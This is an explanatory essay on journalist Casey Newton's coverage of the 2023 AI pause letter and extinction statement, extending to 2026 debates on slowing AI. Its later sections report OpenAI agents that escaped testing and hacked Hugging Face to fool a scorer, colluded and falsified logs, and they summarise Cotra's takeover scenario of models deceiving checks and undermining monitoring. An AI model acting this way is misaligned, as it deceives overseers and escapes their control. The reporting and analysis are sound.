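# Casey Newton on the 2023 AI pause letter and the extinction-risk statement

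## The two appeals of 2023 and Newton's place in covering them

Casey Newton is an American technology journalist. He founded Platformer, a newsletter on technology and democracy, in October 2020, and hosted Hard Fork, a weekly New York Times podcast, with Times columnist Kevin Roose from 2022 to September 2026. In the spring of 2023, he covered two public appeals about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months (the "pause letter"). On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI (the "extinction statement").

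Both appeals followed a rapid series of AI releases. At the end of November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a system that learns statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to predict the next words. Within months, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, a company started by former OpenAI researchers, released their own chatbots. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples of "frontier labs", the companies that train the most capable models. Both appeals reflected a worry about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, though the pause letter also covered much else.

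### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) mainly asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model and had come out only two weeks earlier, so the request mostly concerned models that did not exist yet. Labs could keep selling and improving the ones they had. The letter did not call for a pause on AI development in general, "merely a stepping back from the dangerous ..." towards larger and less predictable models.

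They also wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", but the letter gave few details. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, noticed on the day of its release that it contained neither a definition of a model's power nor a method for checking that a lab had stopped. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) filled in some of this. It proposed the total computation used in a training run as a reasonable stand-in for power, so that a pause could apply to every run above some threshold. Verification would then presumably mean tracking large stocks of computing power, which was a separate proposal in the letter. The institute wanted the pause to be public because it believed that the labs themselves might like to pause but feared losing ground to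 competitors, and that an open commitment by all of them would remove that pressure.

The letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs could not agree quickly. It did not specify which governments should act, or under what law.

The pause letter set out work for the six months. Labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing the work, so that any system meeting the protocols would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers would refocus on making existing models more accurate, more transparent and easier to interpret. Developers would also help policymakers build up AI governance, including new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems, watermarks that help people tell real material from synthetic, auditing and certification, liability for harm that AI causes, public money for safety research, and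 institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption. Nobody could do all of that in half a year. The Future of Life Institute conceded this in its FAQ, where it described the pause as a way to channel political will and let companies that were racing each other coordinate.

The letter based its case for a pause on speed and control. It described an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It then asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us, or risk losing control of our civilisation. Only the last two questions are about existential risk, so a person could sign the letter out of worry about jobs or misinformation alone. The letter also cited OpenAI in support. The company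 had recently written that "at some point" independent review might be important before labs began training future systems, and that the most advanced efforts might need to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The letter responded, "We agree. That point is now."

Staff of the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and the heads of several non-profit groups. Other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. Besides Bengio and Russell, the best-known signatories were Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the politician Andrew Yang. The economist Daron Acemoglu also signed, as did the psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about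 large language models. Two heads of AI companies signed, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, but neither ran a frontier lab. The institute's ten-page version of the letter lists a sample of prominent signatories, three of them research scientists at DeepMind and none from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The letter is dated 22 March, but the Future of Life Institute released it on Wednesday 29 March, after someone had shared the embargoed text on social media. By the Tuesday night, more than 1,100 people had signed, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). The institute counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May and, in its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), more than 30,000 that September. The letter's page now shows 31,810. However, Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, had already claimed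 over 30,000 signers on 31 March, which does not fit the May count. My best guess is that the earlier figure included unchecked names, since the institute had by then found false entries on its list, but the May count is safer to use.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published two months later, is much shorter, a single sentence of 22 words. It states that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability or date, does not explain how AI might kill everyone, and proposes no policy. It is also a little weaker than the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had only endorsed giving it priority alongside nuclear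 war.

Dan Hendrycks, the centre's executive director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that the statement was kept short to unite experts who shared a general concern about powerful AI but might disagree about particular risks or remedies. He said a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. Hendrycks also wanted to correct what he saw as a misconception, common even among AI researchers, that only a handful of people held such fears. He said many held them privately, and called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. The Center for AI Safety likewise wrote on its website that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of the concern, so that experts who worried about extreme risks would know how many others did too.

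More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the extinction-risk statement by the day of publication. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Yann LeCun, the third winner of that award, led AI research at Meta and had not signed, nor had any of Meta's leaders. The signers also included Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu, the climate writer Bill McKibben and several professors at Chinese universities. The Center for AI Safety confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

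Bengio, Russell and Mostaque were among those who signed both appeals, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed only the May statement. In March, Kahn reported that Anthropic would say only that the debate was "helpful", and that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. The pause letter demanded action from the labs, whereas a chief executive could sign the extinction statement and still start training a larger model without breaking any promise in it. Unlike the pause letter, though, the extinction statement carried a warning from the people building the technology that it might be extremely dangerous.

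### Casey Newton

Newton came to this story from covering social networks. Before Platformer, he spent ten years covering Silicon Valley for The Verge, CNET and the San Francisco Chronicle, according to Platformer's *About*. He was Silicon Valley editor at The Verge, a technology news site, where his newsletter, The Interface, grew to 20,000 subscribers, according to Media Voices' *Platformer founder Casey Newton on going solo with a paid newsletter*. *An Interview with Casey Newton from The Verge* (Danco, 2019) described him as one of the most-read people covering Silicon Valley, particularly among insiders. His best-known reporting was about content moderators, the workers who review disturbing posts for companies such as Facebook. It was a finalist in the National Magazine Awards in 2020 and, by Platformer's account, contributed to a $52 million settlement between Facebook and moderators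 who developed post-traumatic stress disorder from their work.

Hard Fork also began with a different focus. Newton (2026), in *What was Hard Fork?*, recalled that when he and Roose pitched the show in 2021, they expected to cover attempts to rebuild the internet on the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. The show's name is crypto jargon. The first episodes came out in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks later. Roose, in *Leaving The Times*, wrote that the two hosts then decided to focus "pretty much exclusively on AI", and that they went on to interview every major AI leader, including Altman and Amodei twice each and Hassabis three times. So Newton had regular access to the three chief executives whose names gave the extinction statement its weight. By September 2026 he was also disclosing in his column that his fiancé worked at Anthropic, Amodei's company.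 The two hosts have since moved to a new AI podcast, Machine Gods, which they make with the American public radio network NPR.

Newton's first column on ChatGPT, *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT*, ran in Platformer within a week of the chatbot's release. He was impressed but uneasy. He had used ChatGPT to write a tribute to his favourite gay bar and a theme song for Hard Fork, and he thought it handled both serious work and "dumb fun" well. But he opened the column with Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Its moderators had temporarily banned answers from ChatGPT because so many looked right but were wrong.

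By the end of March, Newton thought his view of AI had changed a great deal. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, the 30 March column in which he backed the pause, begins "What a difference four months can make". He wrote that if anyone had asked him in November how AI was progressing, he "might have shrugged". He had enjoyed DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, but he had spent years listening to big platforms promote AI, and few products had lived up to the talk. Then ChatGPT, Microsoft's new Bing, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard came out in quick succession.

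The column then lists recent events that had alarmed Newton. A fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat had gone viral the weekend before, and Newton was among the people it fooled. Someone had used the image generator Midjourney to make plausible images of Donald Trump's arrest. Tech companies were cutting staff from their AI ethics teams. A language model from Meta had leaked, and someone soon had it running on a laptop. OpenAI had begun connecting GPT-4 to the internet through plug-ins, and did not answer when Newton asked about the dangers. Nearly everything on the list is a product or incident from the previous few weeks. Theoretical arguments about machines more intelligent than humans play almost no part in his account of why he changed his mind.

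The "shrug" probably exaggerates the change somewhat. Newton was not indifferent in 2022, when he published "How DALL-E could power a creative revolution". He mentioned that piece in early May, in Platformer's *Why I'm having trouble covering AI*, and wondered whether he would still feel fine about it if that revolution turned out to be a step towards a worse one. It might be more accurate to say that he liked the tools throughout, but went from distrusting the grand claims to taking some of them seriously.

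In that May column, published between the two appeals, Newton compared Hinton, who had just left Google and was warning of mass misinformation, job losses and killer robots, with Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of the field, who thought such fears misplaced. Newton did not know how a reporter should write about a new product when experts disagreed so widely about where it led, though he noted that more researchers sided with Hinton. His history with social media made this question more pressing. After the 2016 US presidential election, critics had accused technology journalists of promoting the platforms while neglecting the consequences of their growth, and Newton accepted that he would cover those years differently if he could do so again. He reached no firm conclusion, but he made AI a core subject of Platformer and added to its About page a warning of "serious and potentially existential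 risks to life as we know it".

### From GPT-4 to the extinction statement

Eleven weeks separate the release of GPT-4 from the extinction statement. The entries on Hinton and Altman below draw on Roose.

- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 22 March: the date printed on the pause letter.
- 29 March: the Future of Life Institute releases the letter.
- 30 March: Newton publishes his column in favour of a pause.
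- 12 April: the institute adds a paper of policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*.
- 1 May: The New York Times reports that Hinton has left Google, in part to speak freely about the risks of AI.
- Early May: Newton publishes his column on the difficulty of covering AI.
- 16 May: Altman tells a US Senate subcommittee that AI needs regulation.
- The week before the statement: Altman and two OpenAI colleagues propose an international AI safety body on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency.
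- 30 May: the Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.

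## Newton's case for the six-month pause

Newton backed the pause, with reservations, in "The AI industry really should slow down a little", his column of 30 March 2023. He discounted anything Elon Musk said, relayed the linguist Emily Bender's complaint that talk of doom flatters AI companies, and noted that some people on the first list of signatories had never signed. He called the criticisms "good and necessary", but wrote that "in the end I'm persuaded of their collective argument".

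His reasoning in Platformer goes roughly like this:

1. AI products were already causing trouble. Besides the fake images, the leaked Meta model and the cuts to ethics teams, Newton pointed to machine-written text, which was spreading among students and copywriters and which BuzzFeed had begun to try out that week.
2. The pace of change felt to him "as if it could soon overtake our collective ability to process it". He had four areas in mind: jobs, the information environment, cybersecurity and geopolitics.
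3. Government would need time to respond. Should a model as big as GPT-4 be able to run on a laptop? How freely should models reach the internet? Would an existing agency regulate them, or a new one? Newton expected a "sclerotic" government to answer slowly, and thought people would regret letting the technology accelerate in the meantime.
4. The request was small. A brief pause on models larger than those already out was "a minor request in the grand scheme of things", and the next few months would show what GPT-4 and its rivals did in the real world.
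5. Social media had taught him that speed itself does damage. Lies travelled faster than moderators could act, and platforms had become more resilient by slowing posts as they went viral or by adding context to them.

Newton did not know whether AI would "wreak the havoc that some alarmists are now predicting", but he thought harm was more likely if the industry kept moving at full speed. He also wrote that slowing down "isn't a complete answer", though it might give people a chance to develop one.

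Newton's argument is about adaptation and would hold even if the chance of extinction were zero. It depends only on institutions adjusting more slowly than labs release new models, which is much easier to accept than the letter's warning about losing control of civilisation. The weakest part is the claim about pace, which rests on a feeling. A few weeks of incidents are decent evidence that AI was creating new problems, but poor evidence of how fast society can cope with them. Newton also gave no reason to think that six months was the right length for a pause.

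### Business models and violet teaming

Newton discussed two other ideas alongside the pause. One came from Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, who had argued in February that the business models behind AI deserved more attention than its speed. The fear was that AI systems funded by advertising would be better at manipulating people than anyone expected, which would be dangerous however fast they were developed. A six-month pause would not change the incentives of a company that makes money by influencing users. Newton did not try to rebut this. He could have replied that lawmakers also need time to write rules about business models, but the letter's long list of work for the pause did not mention advertising.

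That July, Klein told the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours that he did not think "We're going to slow you down" was a winning political position. He preferred to make companies meet some requirement before they could release a product. His example was interpretability, the ability to explain what happens inside a system. If Congress required it, labs would have to slow down, because they did not yet know how to do it. Klein's approach has an advantage over a fixed pause because the delay ends when a company meets the standard rather than on a set date. The risk, which Klein seemed aware of, is that the requirement becomes a ban if nobody can meet it.

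The other idea came from Aviv Ovadya, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center who had served on OpenAI's red team for GPT-4. Red teams act as adversaries to find a system's weak points. According to Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*, the GPT-4 testers asked the chatbot how to build weapons of mass destruction, for example. Newton's example was that the model, if left unchecked, would hire an unwitting worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. He wrote that OpenAI fixed this before release.

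Ovadya thought such testing was valuable but too narrow, because it checks what a model produces and not how its release affects schools, journalism or military operations. He proposed "violet teaming", which he defines, according to slides from the National Academies, as identifying how a system might harm an institution or public good, then supporting people in building defences with "that same system". A lab would bring in experts from the affected fields before release and pair them with developers who can build products quickly. Teachers, for example, might use an unreleased model to redesign homework that the model can do too easily. The experts would also look at whether the lab could modify the model to defend against misuse.

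Newton liked the idea of violet teams. He thought companies might adopt it voluntarily or a new federal agency might require it, though he saw it as only part of the regulation needed. It probably addresses his worry about adaptation better than the pause does, because it specifies who should do what with the extra time. But violet teams need a finished model to work with.

### Training or release

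The pause letter asked labs to stop training. Newton shifted from training to release without noting the change. He first described a pause in the "development" of larger models, then wrote of the comfort of knowing that "no larger models will be released", and ended with "slowing down the release of larger language models".

These are different policies. A lab that spent the six months training a far larger model and kept it in-house would break the letter's terms but comply with Newton's closing version. On a literal reading, the letter would allow a lab that had finished training such a model before the letter came out to release it the next day.

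Pausing the release of models seems to suit Newton's purposes better than pausing their training. The public mostly has to adapt to models that people can use, and a strict halt in training would leave violet teams with nothing newer than GPT-4. A halt in training makes more sense if the worry is that a lab might lose control of a model during development, or that the model might leak. Newton's own list included the leak of Meta's model, after which the company could no longer decide who had it.

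In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, gave a more practical reason to focus on training. Training a large model is slow and expensive, and it takes specialised equipment, expertise and good data, so few organisations can do it. Every later step is much easier for a rogue group. Mowshowitz saw relatively little hope of controlling what people built on top of GPT-4, and almost none for Meta's leaked model. Limits are therefore easier to enforce on training, even though most of the harms Newton feared come from use.

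Neither version would have done much about the events that had alarmed Newton. The Pope picture, the Trump images, the leak and the plug-ins all involved existing systems, and OpenAI could have kept adding plug-ins to GPT-4 throughout a pause. Newton could fairly have replied that larger models would cause larger problems, so it made sense to pause work on those first. That argument seems plausible, but he did not make it explicitly.

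### Slowing posts and slowing training

The social media comparison is Newton's only evidence that slowing something down makes it safer, and he gave no figures for it. Even if friction on viral posts works as well as he believed, a platform that slows a post is dealing with something that already exists and is spreading. It runs the whole network, so it does not need a competitor's agreement. It can measure the effect and drop the rule if it fails, and its moderators have a definite job to do in the hours they gain.

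A halt in training has almost none of these features. It stops a product before anyone knows what it will do, it works only if rival companies stop together, and nobody can easily measure the harm it prevented. The comparison fits slow or staged release much better. A company could first give a new model to a small group, or withhold internet access from it, and watch what happens.

Friction also stays in place and slows the spread of every later post, while a six-month pause delays the next model and then lets the industry return to its old speed. If labs were already improving their models faster than governments could learn about them, the gap would start widening again as soon as the pause ended. Governments would still have whatever they had learned in those six months. That could be worth having, but it is a smaller benefit than the one Newton drew from social media.

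### What six months could achieve

Even supporters of the letter expected little from the delay itself. Mowshowitz thought it would have "very little impact on the pace of progress". Labs could keep collecting data and refining their techniques, so a GPT-5 trained six months late would include almost six months of extra progress.

He was still glad the letter existed, because he valued the pause as practice. Labs that had coordinated once, while giving up little, would find it easier to coordinate later when more was at stake, and he thought anyone who waited until coordination was clearly necessary would be too late. He also wanted labs to use the time to improve their safety tests. Before GPT-4's release, ARC had tested whether the model might be an existential threat, but it tested a less capable version than the one OpenAI released, and OpenAI added plug-ins less than two weeks after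 launch. Mowshowitz thought labs could agree on much better tests for a tiny fraction of what training costs.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a more modest reason for the pause in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. He could not see why anyone would ask for six months in particular until a colleague, a long-time sceptic of AI doom, explained why he had signed. The colleague said that researchers had all started writing papers on ChatGPT's safety problems, then found their work out of date. This is close to Newton's hope of using the time to observe GPT-4, and six months is a sensible length for that. But it is much too short for the questions about agencies and laws that Newton also wanted answered, especially if government is as slow as he said. When the six months ran out in September, the Future of Life Institute was still calling for regulation.

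*Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) reported on the day of Newton's column that much of the immediate commentary was critical. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz treated as the unofficial leader of the opposition, argued that regulation rarely works as intended, that a temporary pause could become permanent, and that the United States might lose ground to China. Other critics thought dangerous AI was so far off that there was nothing to pause for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for years, called the letter a step in the right direction but would not sign it because he thought six months was nowhere near enough.

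Mowshowitz himself objected to the letter's standard that labs should build powerful systems only once people were confident the effects would be positive, which he thought came close to a ban. He also disliked that the letter grouped job losses and propaganda with threats to humanity's survival, because those threats call for very different responses. Newton's column has some of the same problem. He called the letter a milestone for "existential AI dread", but nearly all the harms he described would not threaten humanity's survival.

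The strongest objection to Newton's version is probably "overhang". If labs stop large training runs while chips and techniques keep improving, the first model after the pause may be a bigger jump than any before it, which would be harder for society to absorb. Mowshowitz took this objection seriously for long pauses but not for a six-month one. That seems right, but it helps Newton less than it might appear to, because a pause too short to create much of an overhang is also too short to give society much time to adapt.

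### The letter on Hard Fork

On 31 March, the day after the column, Newton and Roose interviewed Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), and Roose raised the letter. Pichai said that there was "merit to be concerned" and that he thought the spirit of the letter was worth putting forward, though he might not agree with all the details. He mentioned the Asilomar conference of the 1970s, where leading geneticists discussed voluntary limits on their own work.

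Newton then asked whether Pichai would recommend any law for the next six months. As an example, he mentioned a friend's view that language models beyond a certain size probably should not run on a laptop, an issue he had also raised in the column. Pichai wanted to start with privacy law and build on existing rules, such as those for health care, because he thought very specific rules were risky while the technology was changing fast.

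Roose returned to the pause and asked whether Google would do it. Pichai said it was not clear to him how. Roose suggested emailing Google's engineers to tell them to take six months off. Pichai asked what that would achieve if other companies carried on, and said he saw "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved". Newton replied only "Yeah." Mollman (2023), covering the interview for Fortune, reported that Pichai would not commit to the idea.

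Pichai's answer is awkward for Newton's argument, because Newton wanted a pause on the grounds that government was slow, but if Pichai was right, a pause needed government to act quickly. The request is small only if the labs agree to it among themselves. Mowshowitz conceded that government enforcement could be extremely costly and intrusive, but said this was no objection to the first six months because no government would be enforcing them. However, the letter itself called for a government moratorium if the labs did not pause.

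Newton also asked about the longer term, distinguishing chatbots that give wrong or biased answers from worries about "AI destroying human civilization". He asked whether Pichai believed the industry was heading towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Newton described as AI that could become superhuman, and whether Pichai wanted to build it. Pichai thought it almost did not matter whether a system counted as AGI, since very capable systems could do real harm either way. Roose asked how likely it was that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and Pichai gave no number. Newton sympathised with Pichai's "tricky position" between people who wanted Google to release products faster and people who feared something terrible. Newton did not tell Pichai that he supported the pause.

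Pichai also described a slow release in the interview. He said Google had launched Bard on one of its smaller models and was holding back more capable ones until it was sure it could handle them. This fits Newton's lesson from social media better than a halt in training does, and Google was doing it without a moratorium. But Pichai also expected to upgrade Bard within days, which suggests that a company under pressure may not slow down much by choice.

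Klein was the guest a week later, on 7 April, in Hard Fork's *A.I. Vibe Check With Ezra Klein + Kevin Tries Phone Positivity* (2023). The episode covered his argument that current business models were inadequate for the moment, and what government could do. Klein had spent years talking to AI researchers, many of whom found the prospect of discovery too attractive to ignore, whatever the risks. If so, that is another reason to doubt that labs would pause voluntarily. Still, in Platformer's *How you want me to cover artificial intelligence*, published in May, Newton wrote that he had been struck by how many executives and researchers were calling for an industrywide slowdown.

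### The slowdown question in 2026

Three years later, on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list that day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

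The statement asks for less than the pause letter did. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) stressed that it calls for the ability to slow down later and does not ask anyone to stop now. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Supporters worried that labs were close to automating AI research itself, after which progress might become too fast to control. Some people wanted more, including Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher. He thought the danger was already great enough for a single lab to stop on its own, which would make it easier for the others to follow. Mowshowitz did not go that far, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

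Sam Altman gave a reason for pacing AI that sounds a lot like Newton's from 2023. He said developers might have to do so to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI had already disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

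*The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton, 2026), a column of 31 August, is about that incident. Its subtitle is "The AI industry is begging for a slowdown. Maybe we should listen?" Newton wrote that new accounts of the attack had started a debate over whether lawmakers should move faster to build mechanisms for pacing frontier AI. He drew on a 91-page report by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, and on a post by Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report. To Cotra, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. In 2023, Newton had interviewed her and Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, about the risks of rapid progress, and he wrote that several of the scenarios they had warned about "have become nonfiction". In *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026), he recalled arguing, a week after the Hugging Face column, that people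 ought to take the labs' warnings seriously. A person can hold that view of the danger without supporting any particular way of slowing down.

In 2023, Newton relied on a series of products and mishaps and on a sense that society could not keep up. In August 2026, he had a detailed outside investigation of AI agents that deceived people and worked together against their developer's wishes. This is better evidence, and it bears on loss of control, which had barely figured in his case for the pause. It also changed the minds of people who had rejected the earlier case. The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *It's worse*, had argued against slowing AI until there was evidence of serious harm, and wrote on 30 August that he thought that point had come.

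In 2023, Newton feared that government would be too slow to write rules. He made a related complaint in 2026, when he pointed out that AI companies were so lightly regulated that OpenAI had not been required to publish as much as it did. The newer evidence also changes which kind of pause makes sense. The agents did their damage during internal testing, so the slower releases that Newton eventually recommended in 2023 would not have prevented it.

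## Newton and the extinction-risk statement

Newton's argument for a pause had little to do with extinction, but within two months he was interviewing people who thought AI might cause it. On 26 May 2023, four days before the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, he and Roose interviewed Ajeya Cotra on Hard Fork. Cotra was then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of AI safety work. The New York Times' *The Surgeon General’s Social Media Warning + A.I.’s Existential Risks* (2023) described her segment as being about how AI "could lead to a doomsday scenario". The episode also covered the US surgeon general's warning about social media and young people.

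Without a transcript of that interview or the text of Newton's 30 May Platformer column, "The AI hallucinations intensify", we can only guess what he doubted in Cotra's account or thought of the statement. His column earlier that month on the difficulty of covering AI suggests that he took the danger seriously but was unsure how likely it was.

### Cotra's route to catastrophe

The extinction statement did not explain how AI might kill everyone. Cotra had an explanation, at least for how people might lose control. The New York Times pointed listeners to her research on the existential risks of AI "unless countermeasures are taken", and 80,000 Hours, which also interviewed her that year, mentioned her article "Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover". By transformative AI she means systems that would change the world about as much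 as the industrial revolution did. The article, from 2022, argues roughly as follows:

1. A company trains a very capable model on many kinds of task, and people reward it for results they like.
2. Those people make mistakes and have biases. The model sometimes scores higher by telling them what they want to hear, or by hiding a problem, than by being honest.
3. The model comes to understand how its training works, so it can behave well whenever it expects a check. Good test results then no longer show that it has the aims its developers wanted.
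4. The company puts many copies to work, including on building better AI, and people can no longer follow everything they do.
5. The copies can now get more of whatever they are after by taking control than by staying obedient.

The argument doesn't require a model that hates people. It covers only what happens if companies rely on ordinary training and fix bad behaviour as they notice it, so someone could accept all of it and still expect things to go well because they expect companies to do more.

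In another article, Cotra illustrates the third step with a child who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. An honest candidate, a flatterer and a schemer may all do equally well in the interview, so the child learns very little from it. The analogy is good, but it leaves out that AI developers can run the same test thousands of times and can look inside the model, although in 2023 they understood little of what they found there.

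The last step seems the weakest, because a model that has learned to cheat on its tasks might keep cheating and never try to take over anything.

An AI takeover also differs from extinction, because AI systems that seized control might leave people alive, though both outcomes count as existential risks.

The chatbot failures that Newton had covered since 2022, such as ChatGPT's plausible but wrong answers on Stack Overflow, resemble a milder form of Cotra's second step, because such answers can also fool the people who rate a model during training. But Cotra worried about models that knowingly conceal the truth. Hallucinations are poor evidence for that, since a chatbot can invent a fact without hiding anything.

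### The scenarios that "have become nonfiction"

Newton kept returning to the subject that year. In September 2023 he interviewed Cotra again, on stage at the Code Conference, a technology industry event, together with Helen Toner of OpenAI's board. He also interviewed Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy and the husband of Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. According to Newcomer's *Cerebral Valley* (2023), Karnofsky wanted strong red lines that would force companies to stop work if their models became too capable to contain, a rule that depends on tests that can detect the danger in time.

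In August 2026, Newton wrote that several of Cotra and Toner's scenarios had come true. He did not say which ones, but the details he reported about the Hugging Face attack give a fair idea.

A swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation. Newton used the column to correct his earlier belief that they had done so to get the answer key. The agents had already worked out how to get the answer to any question, but they had read the paper describing the evaluation and wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would check whether they had found the answers in the intended way. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer so that they could fool it.

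The corrected version is closer to Cotra's argument than the original. Stealing an answer key is ordinary cheating, but these agents had formed a partly mistaken view of how the scorer would judge them and then worked hard to deceive it. They also set up message boards to coordinate, and some volunteered to end their runs early for the good of the group. Others falsified records of the commands they had run. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human to bad behaviour, but none did.

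Newton's remark seems fair if he meant deception and coordination, but it would be wrong if he meant takeover. Most of the agents' attempts to edit their logs failed, and they were after a test score, not lasting control of OpenAI. Cotra thought it would take another jump of similar size before agents tried hard to maintain a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running secretly inside the company. She expected frontier agents to be capable of this within six months. She thought they might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, and she found it plausible that this could end in a takeover.

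Cotra's forecast warrants some caution because she was judging evidence for a theory she had defended for years, but the falsified records do not depend on her interpretation. More unusually, the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to help analyse thousands of pages of transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They had not noticed it lying, but were not confident that they would have.

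### Coxon's resignation

A week later, Newton was about to send out *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab* (2026) when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic.

 

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had 159 million views when Newton wrote about it in "The AI safety vibe shift" on 10 September. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quoted Coxon's estimate that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". Newton writes that Coxon resigned on a Monday, but Platformer dates the edition Newton was finishing at the time to Tuesday 8 September. According to Parekh, the Wall Street Journal reported the news that Tuesday.

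Newton did not think much of the post at first, which he attributed to "the bubble I inhabit". Anthropic employees had resigned over safety before, including one who left in February to study poetry. A reply from Evan Hubinger caught his attention. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He wrote that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His reply got another 41 million views.

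Hubinger had said such things for years. Newton, crediting Nitasha Tiku of the Washington Post, quoted a 2022 talk in which Hubinger guessed that a model which thought it could kill us "just murders us". Since the message was old, Newton offered other possible explanations for the response. Anthropic had become a $965 billion company preparing to go public. Its models had broken out of their test environments and compromised at least three organisations. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and public opinion had turned against AI. Newton wrote that back in 2022 "AI felt less serious".

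This is plausible, but the list mixes reasons to pay attention to a warning with reasons to believe it. Anthropic's valuation makes a warning from its staff more newsworthy without making extinction any more likely, but the escapes are evidence of how models behave when developers fail to contain them. These all changed over the same few years, so it is hard to know which of them influenced the public, or whether people would have reacted the same way to Coxon without the Hugging Face attack.

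Newton also pointed to Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI development and seek international agreements to do the same. The bill goes much further than the pause letter, which did not object to superintelligence if developers could show it was safe. Newton was unsure whether the bill would reach President Trump or whether the administration would sign it. Republican Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. An investigation into one company's conduct is a much weaker sign of belief in existential risk than a bill to ban superintelligence, but together they support Newton's claim that concern had spread to both parties.

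### When existential risk became mainstream

In March 2023, Newton called the pause letter a "milestone" in the spread of existential dread about AI to the mainstream. In the "vibe shift" column, he wrote that the mainstream had "largely written off existential risk as a fantasy", despite years of ominous talk. A week later, in his farewell to Hard Fork, he wrote that Roose's February 2023 conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot had brought AI safety discussions "into the mainstream".

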